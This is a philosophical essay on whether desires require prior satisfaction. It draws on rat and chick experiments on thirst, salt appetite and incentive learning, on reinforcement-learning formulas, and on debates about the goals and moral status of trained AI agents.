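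Historical theories also have odd implications about what some trained networks want. The maze agent from the first section was rewarded for leaving the maze, so a historical theory will probably imply that its goal is to leave. But the agent came to pursue green things, and in a maze with a grey exit and a green plant, it goes to the plant. On the historical theory it has made a mistake, whereas on a dispositional theory it has got what it wanted. The dispositional answer is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

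Language models raise a similar difficulty. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a backward-looking view on which an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. In the first stage of its training, a language model predicts the next word of a text and is corrected when it is wrong. So if a model with only this training writes "I want a glass of water", it presumably succeeds if it has continued the text correctly, whether or not it gets any water. That seems right, which supports the backward-looking view, but a theory of dispositions gives the same result, since the model does nothing to get water.

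### What follows for moral status

Many philosophers think that a being matters morally at least partly because it has desires, which others can fulfil or thwart. If desires need a history, deleting the trained network might thwart a desire, but deleting the identical network that arose by chance could not. Killing Swampman on its first day would thwart no desire either, even if it begged for its life. Anyone who finds that incredible has to give up either the historical theory or the idea that moral status depends on desires alone.

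Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, rely on theories on which a being's desires depend mainly on what it is like now. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language models with added memory and planning. The designers gave one of these characters the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town and asked them what they would like to do there. No party had ever rewarded it, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it was disposed to act in ways that would bring one about, which is enough for a desire on the most popular theories. They also think that a being can have desires without being conscious, so they take seriously the possibility that such systems already have wellbeing and a claim on our moral concern.

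According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, Butlin argued in 2024 that the Smallville characters are agents but probably don't have desires. The slides illustrate the difference with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he sees no point in it. Butlin thinks a state is a desire only if it figures in practical reasoning and the creature acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The characters don't meet the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

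It matters whether this condition applies to a creature's past or its present. If a creature must have acquired its desires in this way, Swampman has none, but if it only needs to be able to revise them when they conflict, Swampman has as many as Davidson. The radio example supports only the weaker condition. The man is odd because turning on radios has no connection with anything else he cares about, and that would be just as odd whatever his past.

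Moral status might depend on feelings rather than desires. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that conscious experience depends on a system's internal features, and sees no reason to think that experiences that feel good or bad require ongoing reinforcement learning. If so, two identical networks running in the same way would either both have such experiences or both lack them. Someone could then keep a historical theory of goals without treating the networks differently, but only by denying that moral status depends on desires.

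Someone who is sure that an agent's desires matter still needs to know what those desires are for. If it is good for the maze agent to get what it wants, a historical theory implies that we should help it find the exit, while a dispositional theory implies that we should leave it with the plant.

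## Experiments in which animals had to learn to want food and water

On Dretske's view, a rat could have a basic desire for water before its first drink, but this desire could not make it go to the dish until it had been rewarded with water for going there. W. G. Hall and colleagues at Duke University found something similar in young rats. Their experiments are among the best evidence for the personal-history version, but interpreting them requires distinguishing appetitive from consummatory behaviour.

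Experimenters test consummatory behaviour by running fluid into a pup's mouth through a fine tube and measuring how much it swallows, so the pup doesn't have to find anything. They test appetitive behaviour by leaving water somewhere in the cage, so the pup has to turn towards it, approach it and start drinking. According to a grant summary from NIH (1998), the US health research agency, rats can lick, lap and swallow from birth, and their bodily state begins to control these movements shortly afterwards. But dehydrated rats do not go promptly to water until well after weaning, which happens at about three weeks.

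### Swallowing before seeking

The personal-history version requires an infant's first feeding to be fairly rigid, as it is in rats. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* describes a study in which Hall and Rosenblatt ran milk into the mouths of pups attached to an anaesthetised mother's nipples. Pups aged ten days or younger did not drink less as they filled up, but fifteen-day-olds did.

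Dehydration does affect how much young rat pups take in, though they do not seem to be seeking water specifically. *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats* compared deprived pups with others that had first received an infusion of milk or saline (salt water without food). Either infusion reduced how much six-day-old pups swallowed in the test, but only milk had this effect at fifteen days. The younger pups had apparently been taking more because they were dehydrated, and the older ones because they were hungry. *Thirst‐induced anorexias and the ontogeny of thirst in the rat* reports that thirst triggered by activating a hormone system in the brain became specific to water only after sixteen days of age. If younger pups want anything when dehydrated, it is probably fluid in general.

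By weaning, then, milk has relieved a rat's dehydration many times. Satisfaction comes before any seeking, as Freud described. But this also means that a long history of relief from fluids is not enough to make a dehydrated rat go to water. That doesn't refute the personal-history version, which says only that satisfaction is necessary.

Mice may start seeking earlier. *A genetically-defined population of amygdalofugal neurons promotes suckling and early postnatal growth* reports that one-day-old pups attached to the nipple sooner if they had spent six hours away from their mother. At any given moment, an unattached pup was nearly five times as likely to attach if it had been isolated than if it had stayed with her. To test whether the isolated pups were hungry or just missed their mother, the experimenters put milk directly into some pups' stomachs. These pups attached more slowly than pups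 given a sham feeding, which suggests that hunger had made the isolated pups attach sooner.

Earlier studies had found no such effect in rats until the second week. The mouse result shows that hunger can affect how quickly an animal approaches its food almost from birth. But a day-old mouse has normally fed already, so a defender of the personal-history version can say that it learned quickly. Ruling that out would require testing a pup that had never had milk.

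### One drink while dehydrated

A rat's cells lose water when the fluid around them becomes too salty. Researchers can cause this by injecting a salt solution, and eating dry food has the same effect. Milk contains water, so many young rats probably don't face this problem regularly until they start eating solid food. Myers and Hall report that rats normally start going to water in response to dehydration only after they have had experience with dry food.

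This might have been a coincidence, since rats start eating dry food at the age when their brains are maturing. But *The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that young rats were slower to start going to water when dehydrated if the experimenters had kept them from becoming dehydrated earlier, and that a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish the response. If the behaviour had depended only on age, neither treatment should have mattered. Preventing the experience delayed the behaviour but may not have abolished it, so a rat without such experience might still look for water eventually.

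A rat that drinks while dehydrated might get used to dehydration, become familiar with water, or learn to respond to dehydration by drinking. Myers and Hall tested these possibilities in weanling rats. The rats drank differently when next dehydrated if they had previously started to drink while dehydrated, but not if they had experienced only dehydration or only water.

Experienced rats drank a larger share of their water early in the test, but inexperienced rats drank about as much in total. This counts against the view that the inexperienced rats had no desire for water. A defender of that view could reply that they came across the water by chance, swallowed automatically once it was in their mouths, and learned to want it during the test, and the totals alone don't rule this out.

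The same laboratory later studied hunger, and Changizi, McGehee and Hall concluded in 2002 that young rats also have to learn to seek food when they have gone without it. If so, the need for learning is not limited to thirst, though this evidence comes only from young rats.

It is not obvious how one drink could teach a rat so much. Drinking quenches an adult's thirst within moments, long before the body has absorbed the water. This quick relief seems to be learned as well, which would mean that it isn't what rewards the first drink. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, arranged for animals to drink without absorbing any of the water. Activity in brain cells that promote thirst still fell in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed low for tens of minutes. After repeated sham drinking, the effect faded. Liu and colleagues conclude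 that the relief is a prediction, based on experience, that water passing through the mouth will soon rehydrate the body.

They did not study first drinks. If their conclusion applies to those too, a rat's first drink of water might bring little immediate relief, unless drinking milk had already taught the rat to expect some. The full relief would come many minutes later, when the rat might be doing something else. Perhaps water in a dry mouth is rewarding enough by itself. In that case the first drink would still reward the rat for going to the water, though perhaps before it had met the rat's need.

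### Chicks that peck before hunger matters

Hogan (1994), in *Structure and development of behavior systems*, describes a similar delay in chickens. Chicks begin pecking within a few hours of hatching, but until they are about three days old, whether they have eaten doesn't affect their pecking. They can survive this delay because they hatch with some yolk left to live on.

In Hogan's experiments, hunger came to influence how much chicks pecked at food or sand only after experience that involved pecking, so growing older was not enough. Hogan inferred that a chick has to learn that pecking leads to swallowing, and later experiments supported this. If an experimenter put food straight into a chick's mouth for days, this would presumably relieve its hunger without causing hunger to influence its pecking.

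This result supports the personal-history version less than it first appears to. Hogan found that associating pecking with swallowing was both necessary and sufficient, so the chick does not also have to find that swallowing makes it less hungry. It learns what follows from its own pecking, and it may never have relieved a shortage that way.

Chicks also learn what counts as food before hunger influences their pecking. From the first day, they associate an object's look with its taste and feel, and treat it as food or not accordingly. The longer-term effects of eating something can change this classification only after the third day. So a chick's early preferences depend on how things taste and feel in its mouth, not on which things have nourished it. This experience is a form of prior acquaintance and perhaps of pleasure.

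Hogan found a different pattern in dustbathing, in which a bird squats and works dust through its feathers to remove excess oil. Chicks begin dustbathing at about a week old. As early as eight days, they dustbathed more the longer they had gone without dust, and this seemed to require no particular experience. Chicks that grew up on wire mesh developed almost the same movements as chicks that had sand.

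Chicks have to learn where to dustbathe. At first they make dustbathing movements on almost any surface, including stones. Vestergaard and Hogan let some chicks practise on a skin covered in junglefowl feathers, and a few developed a lasting preference for feathers over sand or coal dust. The drive to dustbathe therefore seems to be inborn, while chicks learn from experience what to dustbathe in.

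It is unclear what the experience contributes. Hogan notes that chicks came to prefer peat only gradually, so something about bathing in it must have mattered. It might have been the cleaner feathers, the feel of the peat, or just the greater ease of making the bathing movements in it. If the feel was enough, the chick needed contact with the peat but did not need the peat to clean its feathers.

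### Thirsty rats and sugar water

The rats in the next experiments were adults that had eaten and drunk all their lives, but they still had to learn how much a particular food or drink was worth to them when they were hungry or thirsty. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues call this incentive learning, and they think an animal does it by consuming the food or drink while in that state.

The basic experiment, by Dickinson and Dawson, went as follows, according to Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*:

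1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought sugar water and the other brought dry food pellets.
2. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry.
3. They counted how often the rats pressed the lever while it delivered nothing. The rats could not taste anything during the test, so they had to rely on what they already knew.

Thirsty rats pressed a lever more if it had brought sugar water than if it had brought pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, what the lever had brought made no difference to how much they pressed.

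These rats knew what sugar water was like and presumably knew what it was like to drink when thirsty, but they had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. Becoming thirsty did not by itself make them prefer sugar water to dry pellets.

Lopez and colleagues asked whether rats have to learn, in the same way, that a drink is worth less when they are not thirsty. They tested 32 rats with either a lemon-flavoured maltodextrin solution or sugar water containing bitter quinine. For six days the rats alternated between free access to water and going 22.5 hours without it. Half tried the solution when they were thirsty and half when they were sated. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. In the test, the lever delivered nothing, and half of each group was sated. The table gives each group's presses in the last training session, followed by later presses as a percentage of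 that number.

| Tried the solution while | Tested while | Last training session | Lever delivering nothing | Solution available again |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sated | sated | 314 | 40% | 71% |
| thirsty | sated | 271 | 107% | 77% |
| sated | thirsty | 293 | 66% | 96% |
| thirsty | thirsty | 301 | 53% | 85% |

Sated rats cut down their pressing in the first test only if they had tried the solution while sated. The other sated rats pressed about as much as they had when thirsty. Once the lever delivered the solution again, both sated groups pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups did. Each group had only eight rats, but the main difference was statistically reliable.

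In another experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another. They had tried one solution while thirsty and the other while sated. When they were sated again, they cut down mainly on the action that had brought the solution they had tried while sated. So the rats had learned about a particular drink and had not just become less active.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite shift, from sated in training to thirsty in the test, and found the same pattern. Thirst increased lever pressing only in rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever delivered the solution again, thirsty rats pressed more than sated ones, with or without that earlier experience. Four of the 32 rats never learned to press, which left seven in each group. Lopez also took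 part in the 1992 study, so this replication is not fully independent, but it used a different laboratory and strain of rat.

### A missing desire or missing knowledge

These experiments show that some animals do not seek a thing, or do not seek it harder, until they have consumed it while they needed it. According to the personal-history version, they also do not want it until then. But wanting something does not always lead to seeking it. A man who wakes up with a headache in a friend's house may want relief but stay in bed because he does not know that there are painkillers in the bathroom. If his friend tells him about them, he will get up at once.

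The dehydrated weanling could be in the same position. It might want its discomfort to stop, or even want something wet, without knowing that the liquid in the dish would help. One drink would teach it that, and it would go to the dish next time because of a desire it already had. The action-based theory allows for this, since an animal can want something but do nothing because it doesn't know how to get it.

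The defender can say that this credits the rat with a desire without evidence. If nothing in the rat's behaviour is directed at water, the simplest description is that it needs water but does not yet want it. That is a fair point about a rat that sits still, but it would be less persuasive if inexperienced, dehydrated rats searched the cage, tried one thing after another, and stopped when they found something to drink. The time they took to start drinking does not show whether they searched in this way.

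Even if the defender is right about these rats, the experiments show only that one desire arises from one kind of experience. Other desires could still arise without such experience, so the general rule does not follow. If the knowledge reading is right, the rats are not a counterexample to the rule either, because milk had relieved their dehydration before and they may have wanted the same relief from a new source.

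Incentive learning is harder to explain as the animal not knowing how to get what it wants. Dickinson and Balleine think a rat presses a lever because it knows what pressing brings and values that outcome, and that it learns these two things separately. Their best evidence comes from making a food or drink unpleasant, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005). Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then received an injection that made them ill. The next time, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again in between. If they had simply learned that sugar water leads to illness, they should have pressed less even without that second taste.

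Something similar happens to people. A woman who was ill a few hours after eating oysters may order them again a month later and discover at the first mouthful that she can't stand them. She already knew how to get oysters. The illness had changed how she would react to them, but her desire for them didn't change until she tasted them again.

Robert Rescorla got a different result. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and he made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. They then did less of the action that had brought that food, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close the action is to the reward, since in their own earlier studies illness immediately affected how often rats pushed open the flap in front of the food.

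In one experiment, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Straight after training, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected straight after training performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and made no further difference to the second.

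The same rat can behave as if it no longer wants sugar water when it is one step away from it, and as if it still does when it is two steps away. It would be odd to say that such a rat simply wants sugar water or simply does not. This also limits what a single test can show, because an animal that shows no sign of a desire at the lever might show one closer to the food.

Incentive learning does not require earlier satisfaction. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, the experience that mattered was drinking the solution when the rats did not need it, which taught them that it was then worth little. This can hardly count as satisfying a thirst. The rats needed to have consumed the solution in that bodily state, whether or not it did them any good. Rats without this experience kept pressing for the solution as if nothing had changed, so they lacked an up-to-date value for something they already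 wanted.

A better test would let an animal become familiar with something it does not need, and then make the animal need it for the first time. The rats that Lopez and Paredes-Olay trained while sated come close to this, although they had previously been thirsty and drunk water. Those that had never drunk the flavoured solution while thirsty did not press harder for it when they became thirsty. But rats that are short of salt for the first time go straight to a place where they once found it.

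## Experiments in which animals wanted what had never satisfied them

Salt is useful for testing whether an animal can want something that has never satisfied it. *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite* (Grove and Knight, 2024) reports that a rat's kidneys retain sodium so well that the animal can go more than a month without eating any before it runs seriously short. A laboratory rat on ordinary food has therefore probably never been short of salt, so an experimenter can produce the first shortage of its life.

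Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, gave rats salt water in one compartment and, on alternate days, plain water in the one next to it. They then let the rats into both compartments with nothing to drink in either. Rats that were short of sodium preferred the salt-water side, and normal rats preferred the plain-water side. When the experimenters reversed which rats were short of sodium, the preferences reversed too. The rats had learned where the salt was without being rewarded for it, and they used this knowledge once they needed salt.

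However, these rats had drunk the salt water, so a defender of the personal-history version can say that they had enjoyed it or that it had quenched some thirst. A stronger test would use salt that the animal has only ever disliked.

### A lever that announced something disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink anything that strong, so the experimenters ran it into their mouths. Twelve female rats learned about three metal levers:

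- One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the salt solution followed.
- A second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, and a pleasant sugar solution followed.
- A third lever came out and nothing followed.

The rats received the solutions no matter what they did. They soon began to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

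After at least 50 pairings of the lever with the salt, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that imitate the effects of a severe sodium shortage. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any salt or sugar. Although the rats had not tasted salt since the injections, they approached the salt lever the first time it came out and were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

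After the injections, the rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and almost never approached the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers. Robinson and Berridge allow that nibbling the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. More than 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make at pleasant tastes, mostly near the end of the salt lever's appearance, just before the salt would normally have come, so they were probably anticipating salt and not just responding to the lever itself.

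The rats tasted the strong solution again only after this test. This time they reacted to it mostly as something pleasant, and showed less than half as much disgust as before. That night they drank 20.67 millilitres of a weaker, 3% solution, compared with 2.67 millilitres in their normal state.

A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted the rats much less. Their most recent experience of the strong solution had been good, so if they had been going by past experience, they should have kept approaching the lever.

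Only twelve rats were tested, but nearly all of them behaved this way, and an earlier experiment from the same laboratory fits the result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that learned that one tone signalled very strong salt and another signalled sugar. Cells in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, fired strongly at the sugar tone but not at the salt tone. When the rats became short of sodium for the first time, the cells fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone. As in the later experiment, this happened before the rats had tasted salt again.

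### Why a stored value predicts avoidance

Many theories of learning hold that an animal stores a value estimate for each cue, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow it. In temporal-difference learning, the best-known theory of this kind, the estimate changes only in response to the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. If a single outcome follows the lever directly, the rule is

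new V = V + α × (r − V)

where V is the lever's value estimate, r is the reward that follows, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose training has brought V down to −1.25 and α is 0.1. Sodium deficiency does not change any term in the rule, so V is still −1.25 when the lever next appears, and the rat should keep away. In the test nothing followed the lever, so r was 0. The first appearance would raise V to about −1.13, and further appearances would bring it closer to zero but never above it. If the experimenters had started giving salt again and the rat now found it worth +1, V would have needed eight pairings to become positive. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that temporal-difference learning predicts that the rat will avoid the lever until it finds the salt unexpectedly good, and will then slowly come to approach it.

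Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula in which the state of the body changes what a cue is worth at once. They were modelling incentive salience, the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it approach. For cases like the salt lever, the formula is

Ṽ(s_t) = r_t + log κ + γV(s_{t+1})

Here Ṽ(s_t) is the incentive salience of the cue at time t, and r_t is the learned value of the reward that goes with it. The last term is the learned value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ because it comes later. The new element, κ (kappa), represents the current state of the body. If that state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value.

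In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the learned value of a salt cue falls to about −1.25. If nothing else is due to follow, a shortage that raises κ to 5 adds ln 5, or about 1.61. This brings the cue's value to about 0.36, so the rat should approach the cue the first time it sees it during the shortage. If κ rises only to 2, the cue's value is about −0.56 and the rat should still keep away.

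The formula has a second form, in which κ multiplies the learned worth instead. This suits a cue for sugar, which an animal may find more or less attractive but does not usually find repulsive. It would be wrong for the salt lever, because multiplying −1.25 by 5 gives −6.25, and the rats should have fled. Zhang and colleagues say that the situation determines which form applies, but neither the form nor the size of κ can be worked out from the formula in advance, so it describes the sudden change better than it predicts it.

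The formula also assumes the most important fact here, which is that each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt raises the value of cues for salt but not of cues for sugar. These rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned this connection from salt relieving a shortage, and it was presumably inborn.

### What the rats had already met

The rats had tasted the strong solution at least 50 times, and the lever attracted them only because they had learned to associate it with that taste. So the experiment is evidence that a desire doesn't require prior satisfaction, but not that it doesn't require prior acquaintance with the thing desired. In Plato's terms, memory put the rats in touch with salt, but they remembered it as disgusting. They had no memory of salt relieving a shortage, which he thought a desire of this kind needs.

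A defender of the personal-history version might reply that the rats had already eaten mildly salty food. They may have been slightly short of salt at times, and this food may have helped. They could then have generalised from it to the strong solution. Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain for its relevance to AI safety, raises this possibility in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

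When two other researchers repeated the experiment with the lever and the chain, thirsty rats worked harder for sugar water straight away, without first having drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine found the same when they tried it, and noticed that the sugar water was weaker than usual. They suggested that it tasted to the rats much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so the desire may not have been new.

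That explanation is less convincing for the salt result. If rats take over a month without sodium to become seriously short, those on ordinary food are unlikely to have felt a shortage and had it relieved. Rats also don't seem especially fond of mildly salty food when they don't need the salt. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* gives figures from an earlier study in which rats chose between food with 0.5% added salt and the same food without it. The salted food made up 37% of what normal rats ate and 78% of what sodium-depleted rats ate.

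Still, no one can be sure that salt had never pleased these rats in any form. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* reports that mice normally like weak salt solutions. The rats probably wanted salt in general, by the test of the biscuit and the mango, since they drank the weaker solution eagerly that night. A defender of the personal-history version can therefore say that salt had satisfied them before, because small amounts had tasted nice. But that pleasure would not explain why the lever became attractive only when they were short of sodium, or why it stopped being so attractive afterwards. If the personal-history version survives in this way, it no longer explains where the desire came from.

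#### The boy who craved salt

In a better-known case, Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described in 1940 a boy of three and a half who ate salt straight from the shaker and died after about a week on an ordinary hospital diet. By eating the salt he had in effect been treating himself, because his adrenal glands were diseased and his body could not keep the salt it needed.

His case is often cited as evidence of an inborn appetite, but it is much weaker evidence than the rat experiments. His parents remembered that he began licking the salt off crackers when he was about one. If he was already ill by then, the salt may have made him feel better, and he could have learned to want it as a result. The experimenters knew that the rats had consumed no salt between the start of the shortage and the test. The boy is also a single case, and other evidence from people is poor. *Salt need needs investigation*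 says there is no reliable study in which salt-deficient people spontaneously wanted salt, although it mentions two possible exceptions.

### Did the rats want salt?

The defender can also deny that approaching the lever expressed a desire. On the careful version of the action-based theory, wanting salt means being ready to do whatever one believes will produce it. Gnawing a lever doesn't produce salt, and the rats had no reason to think it would.

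Rats do poorly by that standard. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier reports that rats short of salt for the first time did not pursue actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. Byrnes describes a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in which rats lived for a time with a lever and two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For half the rats, the lever opened the salt door and the water door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and made the rats feel short of salt. The rats pressed the lever equally often whether it had brought them salt water or plain water. The shortage did make them press more, and more still if they had tasted the salt water more often, so being in that cage seems to have excited them.

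So a first salt appetite draws rats towards things and places they associate with salt, but does not seem to make them use what they know about how to get it. This is more than a reflex, because the same shortage can produce different behaviour, from nibbling a lever to choosing a compartment, depending on what the rat has learned about where salt is. It is also more than the newborn's extra swallowing, since the rats had nothing in their mouths. If a desire only has to direct an animal towards its object, these rats wanted salt before it had ever relieved them, but if a desire must also guide the choice of means, they may have had to taste salt first.

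### Two routes from need to action

The salt rats responded to a new need at once, but thirsty rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they would press a lever more often to get it. Byrnes explains this difference by proposing that a bodily need can affect behaviour in two ways.

The first is through learned value. The brain learns to predict how good a plan will turn out, using all the information it has, including how the body feels. A rat that has enjoyed sugar water while thirsty learns that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. The next time it is thirsty, the thought of pressing the lever for sugar water appeals to it. A rat without that experience has no basis for that prediction.

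The second way depends on inborn responses. The brain also learns to predict particular events, such as a salty taste. These predictions reach inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make the rat approach the lever when its body is short of salt and respond differently when it has enough. The rat has to learn that the lever goes with salt, but it does not have to learn that salt is good when its body is short of it.

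Thirsty rats presumably have an inborn response to water too, so Byrnes needs to explain why it didn't help them at the lever. He suggests that predictions of particular events fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes before the event, while predictions of value fade much more slowly. In the salt experiment, the sound lasted eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment it stopped. In the lever experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to where the food or drink came out, and push open a flap.

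He illustrates this with Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate some watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

#### The flap and the lever

If Byrnes is right, a new bodily state should immediately change what rats do just before eating, even if they need incentive learning before it changes their earlier steps. A 1992 experiment by Balleine happened to test this, because the rats had to press a lever or pull a chain and then open a flap to reach the food.

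Some rats learned the task while hungry. When Balleine tested them full, they kept pressing the lever frequently but did not open the flap. Others learned it while not hungry. When he tested them hungry, they pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Neither group had undergone the incentive learning that would have changed their lever pressing.

This is good evidence for the proposal. The food and the hunger were the same for both actions, so the contrast cannot be due to a difference between salt and sugar water. The result also extends the salt finding to a more ordinary appetite, since hunger made the second group go to the flap before they had eaten that food while hungry. It also agrees with the experiments on rats that had to perform two actions in order, in which illness reduced the second action before it affected the first.

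The flap may have smelled of food. Byrnes considers this possibility, but says that a more systematic study in 1995 found the same pattern, in which incentive learning affected actions just before the food only slightly and earlier actions more.

It is unclear whether nearness is what matters, because the flap was both closer to the food than the lever and the place where food appeared. Animals tend to approach such places whether or not doing so gets them anything. That would make the flap a cue, like Robinson and Berridge's salt lever, and the important difference would be between approaching a cue and choosing an action for its consequences. An experiment could test this by letting rats press a lever that immediately puts salt into their mouths. If nearness matters, they should press more as soon as they are first short of salt, but if the kind of action matters, they should have to retaste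 the salt first.

Byrnes qualified the proposal in a January 2026 update. He points out that after Dickinson had gagged on the watermelon, just thinking about it would have made him feel sick, even from far away. So at least in people, some predictions of bodily reactions can occur at a greater distance than Byrnes had suggested.

#### A separate value for each need

Millidge and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which an animal learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by its current needs:

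V(x) = Σ m_i V_i(x)

V_i(x) is how much reward of type i the animal expects in situation x, and m_i is how much it currently cares about that type. Suppose a rat has learned that the salt lever predicts one unit of salt. If m_i for salt is normally −1 and a shortage changes it to +1, the lever's value goes from −1 to +1 with no new learning. The third lever's value stays at zero because it predicts no salt. This single rule accounts for all three levers, an advantage over a formula that has to switch between adding and multiplying.

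But the model seems to make a wrong prediction. In it, each value also spreads back to earlier steps, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water should therefore have pressed it more as soon as they became thirsty, but they didn't. Millidge and colleagues could say that another part of the brain controls lever pressing, but they would then need two routes, as Byrnes does.

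On either account, past experience tells the rat what is coming, and something inborn determines what that is worth to a body in need.

### Inborn appetites and learned seeking

Physiologists have found some of the inborn mechanisms behind salt appetite. When the body is short of sodium, the adrenal glands release more aldosterone, a hormone that acts on a small group of cells in the brainstem. Grove and Knight report that activating these cells is enough to make an animal seek salt, and that silencing them reduces the appetite. In mice, one group of cells seems to make sodium more appealing and another to make strong salt less unpleasant, according to *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*.

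The change also affects cells that release dopamine, which many researchers think carry the signal that drives reward learning. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* recorded from these cells in six rats. Their activity fell when a normal rat tasted salt and rose when a sodium-depleted rat did. So the body's state can change whether a taste works as a reward, even if the animal hasn't learned this from earlier relief.

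The taste of salt also normally ends the appetite. If an experimenter puts salt directly into an animal's stomach, the sodium in its blood rises within 15 minutes, but Grove and Knight say the appetite may take up to eight hours to disappear. On Russell's theory, an animal desires whatever quiets it, so the appetite looks more like a desire for the taste of salt than for the sodium the animal's body needs.

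Grove and Knight call thirst innate too, but an animal can be born with cells that make it drink when it is dehydrated and still have to learn to look for water. Activating these cells is unpleasant, and animals will press a lever to stop it. Activating them can also make cues for water more attractive. But an adult animal in such an experiment has normally drunk many times before, so its behaviour doesn't show what its first thirst was for. Grove and Knight also say that nobody yet knows how these circuits produce a motivation specifically for water or for sodium.

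The two appetites still differ. Tasting salt without needing it was enough to prepare the adult rats, but experience with water alone was not enough for Myers and Hall's weanlings. Byrnes's proposal may explain some of this difference, because a dish across the cage is a much weaker sign of water in the mouth than a sound that is always followed by a squirt. Age may also explain some of it. Researchers could separate these explanations by training weanlings with a lever that signals water in the mouth before dehydrating them for the first time.

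If thirst still turned out to need more learning than salt appetite, the reason might be how often each need occurs. A young rat can depend on its mother's milk while it learns about water, and once it eats dry food it gets thirsty every day. But it may never run short of salt, or it may do so only once, with little time to learn by trial and error what it lacks. Selection would then favour rats that could recognise salt as the remedy without having needed it before.

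## What a reward learner pursues before its first reward

When rats are short of salt for the first time, they approach it because something inborn makes it attractive. Engineers can build a learner with no inborn preferences and see what it does before anything has rewarded it. Such a learner is the most favorable case for the training version, on which an agent acquires only goals that its training rewarded.

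In reinforcement learning, the reward is just a number, and it is often 0. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a value estimate for every action in every situation. The estimate Q(s, a) predicts how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. After each action, the agent revises it:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

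Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new situation, s′. The learning rate α and the discount γ work as they did in the salt lever formulas. The rule is much the same, except that an action also gets credit for the situation it leads to.

### A corridor with a reward at the end

Suppose the agent starts at one end of a corridor ten steps long. It can step forward or back, except at the start, where it can only step forward. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Nothing else gives a reward. All the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

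The agent's first step changes its estimate by 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0), which is 0. Later steps also leave its estimates unchanged until it reaches the end of the corridor. Since no action looks better than any other, the agent chooses at random and takes 100 steps on average to get there. None of those steps is directed at the end.

When the agent reaches the reward, the estimate for the last step rises to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. On the second run the agent wanders as before until it happens to be one step from the end, then goes straight there. The step before the last now leads to a step with a positive estimate, so its own estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.

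| After run | Last step | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 |

The attraction of the far end spreads back one step per run, so after about ten runs the agent heads for it from anywhere in the corridor.

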